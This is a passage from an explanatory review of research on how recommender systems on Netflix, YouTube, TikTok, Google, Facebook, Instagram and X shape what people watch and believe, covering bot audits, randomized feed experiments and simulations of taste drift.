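To estimate the bonus, the researchers needed cases where similar people saw different recommendations. They assumed that after accounting for all the data the recommender used about a user and a title, the remaining variation in what it displayed was as good as random. They then checked the model against an experiment that randomly showed some users more or less of certain categories. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. This is reassuring, although it tests the model's predictions about switching between titles more directly than its predictions about total viewing.

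The model predicts that viewing would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the type of algorithm it used a decade ago, by 12% if it recommended whatever was popular, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. The older algorithm and the popularity list would also make viewing much less diverse, while random recommendations would make it barely more diverse. As with the podcasts, personalisation appears to make consumption more diverse than a popularity list does.

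Zielnicki and colleagues also compared how likely people are to watch a title Netflix has recommended to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. They attributed 51% of the gap to selection, meaning that the people who got the recommendation were already more likely to watch. They attributed another 7% to the boost a recommendation would give whoever received it, and 42% to targeting, meaning that Netflix picks people on whom the recommendation has a larger effect. Crediting the recommender with the whole gap would therefore overstate its influence by a factor of two.

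The model infers each person's tastes from what they have watched and updates them as they watch more, using one fixed rule for everyone. It doesn't distinguish between viewing that changed a person's tastes and viewing that only revealed them. If the woman from the first section has watched six Korean thrillers, the model will predict that she wants a seventh, whether the first one gave her the taste or she always had it. Any liking that years of Netflix recommendations had created would then count as her own taste, and part of the recommender's influence would be included in the 51%. The estimates describe what people with today's tastes would watch under a different system, not what they would have come to like without Netflix's recommendations.

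### A campaign that changed the recommender

In the podcast experiment, the effects faded once the suggestions stopped. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a temporary change whose effects lasted after it ended. To reduce late-night use, a large short-video platform boosted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to get some rest. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly selected group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% among those users, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign.

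Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new data about some users' tastes. The system had rarely shown these users celebrity videos before, so it had little data on whether they liked them. They responded well to the sleep reminders, and the system then showed them more celebrity content even after the reminders had ended. This is the feedback loop described in the first section, started here by a campaign meant to have the opposite effect.

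On this account, users' tastes stayed the same and the recommender became better at serving them. The continued rise in use doesn't show whether this is right, because people who had seen the reminders now had a different feed from those who hadn't. They may always have liked celebrity videos, as the researchers suppose, or a week of reminders may have given some of them the taste. To find out, the platform would have had to give both groups the same feed after the campaign and see whether they still behaved differently.

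## YouTube: telling the recommender's influence from the viewer's own choices

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube kept recommending more extreme versions of whatever people were watching. She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. This is hard to check from viewing records alone, because a drift towards partisan videos could come from what people wanted or from what the site offered them.

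Suppose Daniel and Marcus watched the same 100 videos in the same order in March, 10 of them from far-right channels, and did so again with 100 other videos in September, 40 of them from far-right channels. Daniel had started listening to a far-right radio host on his drive to work, and he would have found 40 such videos by searching if YouTube had recommended nothing. Marcus let the next video play, and without recommendations he would have watched 10, as in March. The recommender's effect is the difference between what a person watched and what they would have watched without it, which is zero for Daniel and 30 far-right videos for Marcus. Recording which recommendations they clicked on wouldn't measure this effect, since Daniel may click on a video that he would otherwise have searched for.

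### Bots that copy a viewer and then stop choosing

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts, or bots, to estimate the recommender's influence separately from viewers' own choices. Earlier studies of people's browsing showed what they watched but not what YouTube had offered them, while those using bots showed what YouTube offered but not what a person with the same history would have chosen.

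The researchers began with Nielsen's records of desktop browsing by 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. From these records they took sequences of 120 YouTube videos that individual people had watched, and selected 125 sequences for the main experiment. They deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels, although sequences with a lot of far-right news made up only 1.12% of all sequences in the records.

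For each sequence, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos, so the recommender had the same information about all four. One bot then replayed the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. If the recommender pulls people towards the extremes, these three bots should watch more partisan videos than the person did.

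On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people they were compared with. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, with zero as the centre and positive scores for the right. The gap between person and bots was small for people who watched centrist news, and it grew with the number of far-right videos among the person's first 60. The researchers estimated that someone with 30 such videos would go on to watch videos scoring roughly 0.1 higher than those watched by a bot that followed recommendations. That gap is large, given that they plotted average scores on an axis from −0.24 to 0.24. It didn't detectably grow or shrink over the next 60 videos, as it might have if the recommendations were becoming steadily more extreme. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

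People who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more of them afterwards. After such bursts, the gap between the person and the bots widened. This suggests that the person's own interests had shifted and the recommendations had not kept up, rather than that the recommender had overreacted.

In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to the history of someone who watched moderate news. Within about 30 videos of the switch, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist viewer. The homepage was also neutral on average by then, but it still showed an occasional far-right video after 90. When the bots had first watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage adjusted more slowly.

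### What the bots can't show

The bots measure exposure, so they can't show whether viewers came to believe what they watched. Like the Netflix model in the previous section, the method takes viewers' existing tastes as given. If YouTube's recommendations gave Marcus a liking for far-right channels over the summer, an experiment that copied his history in September would count that liking as his own preference.

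The bots also do not show what people would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations, because the people they copied saw recommendations. If a sidebar of 30 videos includes one from the far right and a viewer clicks on it, a bot choosing at random will probably watch something milder. The method then attributes the choice to the viewer, who might never have found the video without the sidebar. The experiment is therefore good evidence that YouTube did not push passive viewers toward extreme videos, but weaker evidence about whether it helped willing viewers find them.

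The results also describe YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, which the company said reduced the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. Tufekci may have been right about the earlier version, which nobody can now test. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that a slower experiment might have produced different results.

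### Accounts with fixed tastes

Several newer studies use bots with fixed interests, so a change in the feed can't come from a change in the viewer. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 simulated American accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model classified each video by whether it matched the account's assigned topic and side, and the account watched and liked the matches. Accounts that began with 25 videos from one side of US politics soon had feeds that were 60 to 80% political, mostly from that side. The balance between the sides then stayed about the same for the rest of the 15 days. Accounts that began with videos about vaccines or climate change were shown hardly any more of them, and cooking videos, which the bots also watched, came to dominate their feeds.

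Four TikTok accounts began with equal numbers of videos from both sides of US politics. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their political recommendations started at about −0.7 and drifted to about −0.8 over nine days. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the news may explain part of this. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite lean in 323 earlier experiments, run before the 2024 election (*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*). Accounts that had watched Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their side than Democratic accounts did. Differences in likes, views and follower numbers didn't explain the gap. TikTok's lean may therefore depend on the period, or on how researchers set up and classify their samples.

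Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that YouTube viewers usually pick their next video, while TikTok plays one and lets them react. TikTok viewers therefore have less choice, so the results from YouTube's sidebar may not apply to TikTok or to YouTube's own short videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed recommendations from videos about Taiwan's election and the South China Sea dispute, and found that the recommendations turned to entertainment almost immediately.

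All of Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots had a viewing history, so their experiment doesn't show what YouTube recommends to a newcomer. For *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 12,000 sessions in YouTube's French news section before the 2022 presidential election, using bots with no viewing history. Nearly all the politicians' videos recommended to these bots came from far-left and far-right figures such as Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Florian Philippot. This was true from the first step, and the pattern didn't strengthen much with later recommendations. Figeac and colleagues can't say whether the algorithm favoured these politicians or whether these politicians supplied most of the political videos available. Either way, a recommender could moderate what a committed far-right viewer sees even if the politicians it shows a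 newcomer are mostly from the extremes.

### What Google displayed and what people chose

Researchers can also record both what a site displays and what people do next. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) did this in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens (276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020). The researchers also recorded which results people clicked on and which other websites they visited.

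They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats had shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans had. The table shows the difference in score between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Clicked on in Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

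Google showed the two groups similar news, and they then picked more partisan sites from the results. What people searched for, along with traits such as age, explained most of the small difference in what the groups saw. People choose what to search for, so even that difference isn't evidence that Google was tailoring results to their politics.

The last row is harder to interpret because people reach news sites through Facebook and other feeds as well as by typing an address, so other recommenders could account for some of that gap. The scores also apply to whole sites, so they miss differences between articles on the same site. Similar results for both parties could still influence everyone in the same direction, which experiments with deliberately slanted rankings could test.

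### Steering YouTube towards the news

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) show that recommendations still matter a great deal for what people watch. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users, who installed a browser extension for four weeks, and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. In the second and third weeks, the extension secretly played a news video in a background tab every ten minutes for a randomly chosen group. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. A second group saw banners about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change.

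The background videos gave the recommender a false signal of what people liked. News rose from 7.9% of recommendations in the first week to 16.4% during the intervention, and its share of the videos people watched rose from 4.5% to 18.7%. In the control group, news made up 3.6% of viewing during those two weeks. People therefore watched much more news when YouTube recommended it. The banners promoting the benefits of news had no detectable effect.

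Viewers' own political leanings still affected which videos they picked. Before the intervention, the political and news videos that YouTube recommended to conservatives had an average slant of 0.25, where zero is the centre and positive scores lean right. The videos they watched averaged 0.56. The background videos moved both recommendations and viewing towards the centre, but people kept choosing videos that were more partisan than those YouTube recommended. As in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' findings, a recommender can strongly affect what people watch without pushing them towards the extremes.

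In the fourth week, after the background videos had stopped, the treated group still watched 0.25 more news videos per active day than the control group, about a quarter of the earlier difference of 1.01. As with the sleep reminders in the previous section, this doesn't show a change in taste, because the two groups still had different recommendations. News made up 19% of the treated group's recommendations.

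Yu and colleagues also found no link between watching more news and political participation, hostility towards the other party or several other survey outcomes. But they tested this by relating people's answers to how much news they had watched, controlling for their assigned group. This reintroduces self-selection, which they could have avoided by comparing the answers of the randomly assigned groups.

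### Slanted recommendations and political attitudes

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on a replica of YouTube. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage. In the first three, participants answered questions about the issue and returned a week later to watch videos. They saw an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. A random half got slanted recommendations, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other side. The rest got two from each side. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube, but the researchers made the slant stronger than YouTube's own.

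The slant raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Apart from the slant, people picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than if they had chosen at random. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. The average session was 23 minutes.

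Attitudes barely moved. The researchers averaged each person's answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and calculated that the smallest effect each experiment could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04. An effect of 0.04 would mean 16% of people moving up one step on every five-point question. If the answers had a standard deviation of around 0.25, the smallest detectable effects would be 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. The experiments could then detect many persuasion effects, but not reliably one of 0.03 standard deviations.

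The third experiment, which had the largest sample, did find two effects. Slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who had begun with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. The other experiment on the minimum wage found neither effect, so the evidence for them is weak, but it would be too strong to conclude that the recommendations had no effect.

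The fourth experiment tested Tufekci's idea more directly. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and this made no detectable difference to their attitudes. Moderates' attitudes did shift somewhat depending on whether their series was liberal or conservative.

Liu and colleagues defend the short session by noting that the typical persuasion experiment in the journal that published their study exposed people to its material for only 101 seconds. But the two groups also watched similar videos. A difference of 6 to 12 percentage points across four chosen videos is a quarter to half of one video. In the first three experiments, changing the side of the opening video sometimes moved moderates by two or three times the smallest effect the researchers could reliably detect. That change replaced a whole video and, with slanted recommendations,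 affected the later ones too. A difference of half a video might therefore have too small an effect to detect, even if the videos themselves persuade people.

The replica also didn't adapt its recommendations to each person's viewing history, and participants answered questions immediately after one session. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of personalised recommendations, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Experiments on real social media feeds can follow people for longer. But detecting a change in a small group requires a very large sample, and Liu and colleagues already struggled to recruit enough people for sessions of 15 to 30 minutes.

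## Simulations of tastes under repeated recommendation

The experiments so far have been short. Spotify tested its podcast suggestions for two weeks, and people on the replica of YouTube watched videos for a single session. To find out what a recommender does to someone's tastes over a decade, researchers would have to assign people at random to rival services, keep them there for that long and test their tastes along the way, which nobody has done. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders have little access to platforms' data and can rarely reproduce a study.

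Many researchers therefore simulate the users. They write rules for how a simulated person chooses and how that person's tastes change, then connect a group of such people to a recommender. A simulation can test the same simulated person with several recommenders, cover years in minutes and record exactly what the person likes at every step. But simulated users can change only in the ways the rules allow, so the results depend on how well the rules describe real people.

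### A minimal model of drift

Suppose a single number x describes a man's taste in political videos, with 0 as his starting point and higher numbers for more partisan videos. At each step the recommender shows him a video a little more partisan than he currently prefers, at x + b. Watching it moves his taste a fraction a of the way towards the video. Meanwhile his friends, his job and his older habits pull him back by a fraction λ of the distance he has moved. So at each step:

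new x = x + ab − λx

With a = 0.05, b = 0.1 and nothing pulling him back (λ = 0), his taste moves by 0.005 at every step, reaches 0.5 after 100 steps and keeps moving. If λ = 0.05, the pull grows as his taste moves away from 0, until it cancels the push when λx = ab. His taste therefore settles at ab/λ, which is 0.1.

| Return rate λ | Shift after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Eventually |
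|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.0 | No limit |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

After ten steps the three cases are nearly the same. A short experiment that tests people only at the end of the exposure would measure about the same effect in each, even though the long-run shift could be small or unlimited. The cases would differ once the recommendations stopped. Half the shift would disappear in about 14 steps with λ = 0.05 and in about 140 with λ = 0.005, while with λ = 0 the shift would be permanent.

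The model also assumes that the recommender always has something more partisan to show. If the most partisan video on the site is at 0.3, watching it can't move his taste past 0.3. For some viewers, b could also be negative. The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with milder videos than the heavy far-right viewers they had copied, and the model would predict that such viewers' tastes become more moderate.

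### Fixed tastes and converging behaviour

Some simulations keep users' tastes fixed (a = 0). *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) did this with 100 simulated users. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user picked one item, guided by how high the recommender had ranked it and by nearly complete knowledge of how much they would enjoy it. The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user, measured the overlap in what the two had consumed, and compared it with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

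When a system learned from users' choices only once, the users' behaviour became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. When it retrained at every step, on choices its own recommendations had influenced, behaviour kept converging without a matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with every method except random recommendation. The users who lost the most enjoyment, relative to the ideal recommender, were generally those whose behaviour had converged most with their nearest neighbour's.

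The users' tastes in this simulation never changed, but someone who had only the site's logs might conclude that they had grown alike. When people start to watch or buy more of the same things, that is therefore only weak evidence that their tastes have converged.

### Tastes that reinforce themselves

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, made the opposite assumption. In their main example, a user's interest in an item rises a little when the user clicks on it and falls a little when the user ignores it. Higher interest makes the next click more likely, which raises interest again. They simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, under five recommenders. Interests ran to extremes under all five, though much more slowly when the recommendations were random. Under the other four, both the recommendations and the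 user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

The random recommender is the telling case, because it has no aim and learns nothing. In this simulation the extremes come from the rule for how interest grows, and the recommender only affects how fast they arrive. A simpler version in the paper's appendix shows how much depends on that rule:

new interest = (1 + k) × interest + a constant

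Interest settles if k is slightly below zero and grows exponentially if k is slightly above zero. The drift model is the same equation with k = −λ, so a person's taste is stable in the long run if λ is 0.01 but not if it is −0.01.

Jiang and colleagues call the conditions for runaway interest "very mild", which is less alarming than it sounds because the weaker of their two definitions requires only that interest exceed any given level at some point in unlimited time. Even a taste that always returns to its starting point can meet that definition if random shocks are occasionally large enough. They also acknowledge that researchers typically don't know how real interests change and can't observe them directly.

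Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied a similar loop in a common type of recommender, which describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and predicts liking from how well the two lists match. They use "preference amplification" to mean that a person's interests narrow towards what the system recommends. Facebook (2021), summarizing the work, said that this can happen "for certain user behaviors", so the result again depends on how the simulated users respond. The researchers also ran a test on a real video service. Showing people less potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2%, but this doesn't show that the service had amplified anyone's preferences.

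### Evidence on the return rate

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) criticise both papers in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. They argue that unlimited interest in one kind of content isn't plausible. They also object that in the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, the system's estimate of a taste changes the taste directly, when in reality the estimate could affect the taste only through what the system shows.

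They propose starting from effects that psychologists have measured. Two of these correspond to the two forces in the drift model. Mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar, pulls tastes towards whatever the recommender shows (a). Hedonic adaptation, the tendency of feelings to return to a baseline, pulls tastes back (λ). With these rules, tastes can't grow without limit.

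One experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite provides some evidence on a. People repeatedly saw pictures of made-up products, and their rating of the products' proportions rose by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale with each exposure. For someone who starts at 4, that is about 7% of the distance to the top of the scale, close to the 5% in the example above. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was only 0.03 points, or about 1% of the distance.

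The evidence on λ, the return rate, is much weaker. Students who chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later, on a 100-point scale. People's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it. But these people were tiring of something they still had in front of them, while λ concerns whether a taste for a whole genre fades after the recommendations end. A falling rating for one song is little evidence of that. Curmei and colleagues have not tested their equations on data from a real platform.

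Experiments that follow people after the exposure ends are more relevant. When Spotify removed its podcast suggestions, the differences between its two groups shrank within weeks. If a step in the drift model is a day, λ = 0.05 would halve a shift in two weeks, which is compatible with that result. However, those differences were in listening, and tastes may never have changed.

Even a good measurement of λ over a few weeks might not be enough to predict what happens over years, because the baseline could move too. Suppose the man's baseline moves towards his current taste by 0.5% of the gap at each step, and everything else stays as before, with λ = 0.05. After 100 steps his taste has shifted by 0.13, compared with 0.10 for a fixed baseline, a difference that few studies could detect. After 1,000 steps it has shifted by 0.54 instead of 0.10.

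People might also resist changes in their opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, simulated users who click less often once their opinions have moved too far from where they began, which limits the drift. The return towards the original opinion is again an assumption, for which they cite hedonic adaptation. Their simulated users also respond to exactly how far their opinions have moved, but real people whose views change gradually over several years may not notice.

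### Recommenders that gain from moving tastes

In the drift model the recommender follows a fixed rule. Micah Carroll and his colleagues instead used reinforcement learning in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their recommender learned by trial and error what to show to maximise engagement over many steps. The simulated users were easier to satisfy when they had certain tastes, because those tastes made their behaviour more predictable. The recommender learned to move users towards one of those tastes.

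The learning system achieved an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for a system that planned only one step ahead. Measured by users' original tastes, however, the items they chose scored −0.08, against 1.99 under the one-step system. When the learning system was also rewarded for choices that suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by original tastes rose to 6.21.

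Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the system could gain from changing people, and they say that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured". They also propose a way to measure it. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories to infer users' tastes from what they had seen and chosen, and it did this almost as well as a method that knew the true rules. To use the model on real logs, researchers would first have to assume how people's choices follow from their tastes. They could then check its predictions about choices, but not its estimates of tastes, because the logs don't record people's true tastes.

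A recommender that changes tastes can also score well on the usual measures. Curmei and colleagues simulated one that recommended only items in the direction the user's taste had last moved. It kept the user's taste moving and beat a standard recommender on both engagement and the diversity of what the user consumed. A system that keeps changing what people want could therefore produce a rise in individual diversity like those measured by some studies in the section on Spotify and Netflix.

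*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West) uses a simulation to examine why an algorithm that favours extreme content might not increase how much of it people consume. Simulated users who follow recommendations blindly end up with extreme content, but those who choose for themselves mostly skip it because they don't enjoy it. The system may then learn to recommend it less.

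### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Researchers call it a diversity paradox when a recommender raises individual diversity but lowers aggregate diversity. Barlacchi and colleagues re-examined it with simulations that started from the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, which logs the music people play. After six months of real data, the simulations generated two years of choices, and the recommender was retrained on them at regular intervals.

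The simulated person chose each item from the recommendations with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100%. Otherwise the person chose from a set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they had often chosen before and 20% items new to them.

At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations had spread their consumption more evenly across items. The difference was clear on Last.fm and slight on Amazon. But Amazon purchases as a whole became more concentrated. With one of the eight recommenders tested, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The overall distribution on Last.fm changed much less.

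Compared with the same two years without recommendations, the recommender made individual consumption more varied in most of these simulations. Individual diversity still fell over the course of each simulation, at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain is illusory, but this doesn't follow. Diversity also fell when nobody followed recommendations, so something other than the recommendations must have contributed to the decline.

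One likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which keeps offering people what they have often chosen before. The measure may also contribute, because it depends on how evenly a person's purchases are spread over the items in their history. Someone who has bought coffee, batteries and socks once each has a perfectly even history. A year later she may have bought coffee twelve times and socks twice, and her purchases will look less diverse even if her habits have not changed.

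### Language models as simulated users

Researchers can also simulate users with a language model instead of an equation for taste. In *SimUSER* (2025), Bougie and Watanabe used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave each simulated user an age, an occupation and a personality inferred from a real person's ratings, along with a memory of what it had watched and liked. In one test, 50 of these users browsed a film site that recommended only action and horror, and rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Their ratings of action and horror films tended to rise, particularly after more than 20 pages, while very different genres generally got lower ratings.

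Bougie and Watanabe take this as a sign that their system can reproduce the exposure effect known from psychology, although they call for more validation. It is weak evidence about people. The software stores each film that a simulated user watches and rates, and retrieves relevant entries when the user rates another film. After 50 pages, the prompt for rating a horror film may therefore include records of the simulated user recently choosing and enjoying several others. A high rating is then a plausible continuation of the text, regardless of how repeated exposure affects people. Language models have also been trained on a great deal of writing about people, probably including descriptions of the exposure effect, which they could be imitating.

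Their simulated users matched real ones in some respects. They could often tell which films their human counterparts had watched, and their behaviour correlated with the number of pages people visited in 55 real tests of food recommendations. Those checks cover behaviour at a given time, so a simulated user could pass them all and still change quite differently from a person. The return rate is a particular problem, because a stored sentence about a horror film doesn't fade as a person's enthusiasm might. Unless the designers build in some form of forgetting, an old liking can keep affecting the ratings. A better test would be to run an exposure experiment on people, repeat it on simulated users built without knowledge of the results, and compare the two groups again a month after the exposure ended.

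### From a possible outcome to a real one

A simulation can show that an outcome is possible under stated rules. That is sometimes enough to refute an argument, as when Chaney and colleagues simulated users whose behaviour converged even though their tastes never changed. A simulation can also identify which parameter determines the outcome, so that experimenters know what to measure. It can't show that the outcome happens to real people, because a slightly different return rate would fit the same short experiments but produce a different long-term outcome.

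## Facebook, Instagram and X: switching the feed algorithm off and on

In an algorithmic feed, a recommender system orders the posts, usually by how likely the user is to react to each one. The feed can include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Researchers have switched people's own Facebook, Instagram and X accounts between the two for weeks or months, which is much closer to ordinary use than a single session on a replica of YouTube.

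### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In August 2020, Facebook and Instagram invited some of their American users to join a study of that year's presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random selection of the volunteers to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the others on the usual algorithmic feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The team included researchers from Meta, which owns both platforms.

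The chronological feed made people use the platforms less. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), the team's own summary, reports that people on the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time than the average monthly user. People on the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the algorithmic group. Some people on the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*), so the experiment partly compared Meta's algorithms with those of other companies.

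The chronological feed also changed what people saw, especially on Facebook:

| Content on Facebook | Usual share of the feed | Change with the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | +15% |
| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +69% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | −43% |
| Sources that share the user's politics | 53.7% | −10% |
| Sources from the other side | 20.7% | −10% |

Guess and colleagues predicted that the chronological feed would reduce affective polarisation (hostility between supporters of opposing parties) and polarisation over policy. They found no significant change in either, or in political knowledge or turnout. Two companion experiments on Facebook also left polarisation unchanged. One removed all reshared posts, and the other cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

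These null results are good evidence against large effects. If the researchers had split the 23,000 Facebook users evenly, the formula in the first section gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.04 standard deviations. The true figure was probably higher, because they weighted the answers to resemble Facebook's wider user base. They could easily have missed an effect of 0.03. The effects of the changes in content might also have offset each other, since people saw more content from untrustworthy sources but less uncivil content.

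The researchers suggested that three months may have been too short, and that participants' friends were still using the algorithm, which affected the posts those friends passed on. Two leaders of the project, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, added that the platforms had been around for a long time. If the algorithm had changed people's views years earlier, switching it off in 2020 might not have changed them back.

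### Emergency changes during the study

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

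Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (the table gives the same difference as a 69% rise from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one). If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%. This estimate is rough because the drop covered little more than half of the experiment, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden part of the effect of the changes.

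Guess and colleagues responded in a letter to the journal. They had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but this doesn't fully answer the objection that the system changed partway through the study. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely, Courthouse News reported. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous but warned that Meta had set the agenda in ways that made the researchers less independent.

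Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, so their data can't show whether attitudes would have changed in a more ordinary autumn. But for part of the experiment, the control group used a feed that Meta had deliberately toned down, so the null results are weaker evidence about the algorithm people normally use.

### Both switches on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without X's help. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". That July, the researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and paid them to stay on one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The main analysis covers the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always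 or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore test the effect of switching in either direction. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed on the chronological one. They made the reverse comparison among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed.

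Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of policy and news attitudes (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved them 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction, but this effect was not distinguishable from zero.

The table shows the average answers in all four groups at the end of the study, in percent.

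| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Unfavourable to President Zelensky of Ukraine | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |

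Neither switch detectably changed people's partisanship or affective polarisation. The shift in attitudes seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats. However, Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

### How the influence could survive the switch

To see what the algorithm was promoting, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then classified the posts. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

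People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow different accounts. Of these people, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and the increase was clearest for the accounts of conservative activists. Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

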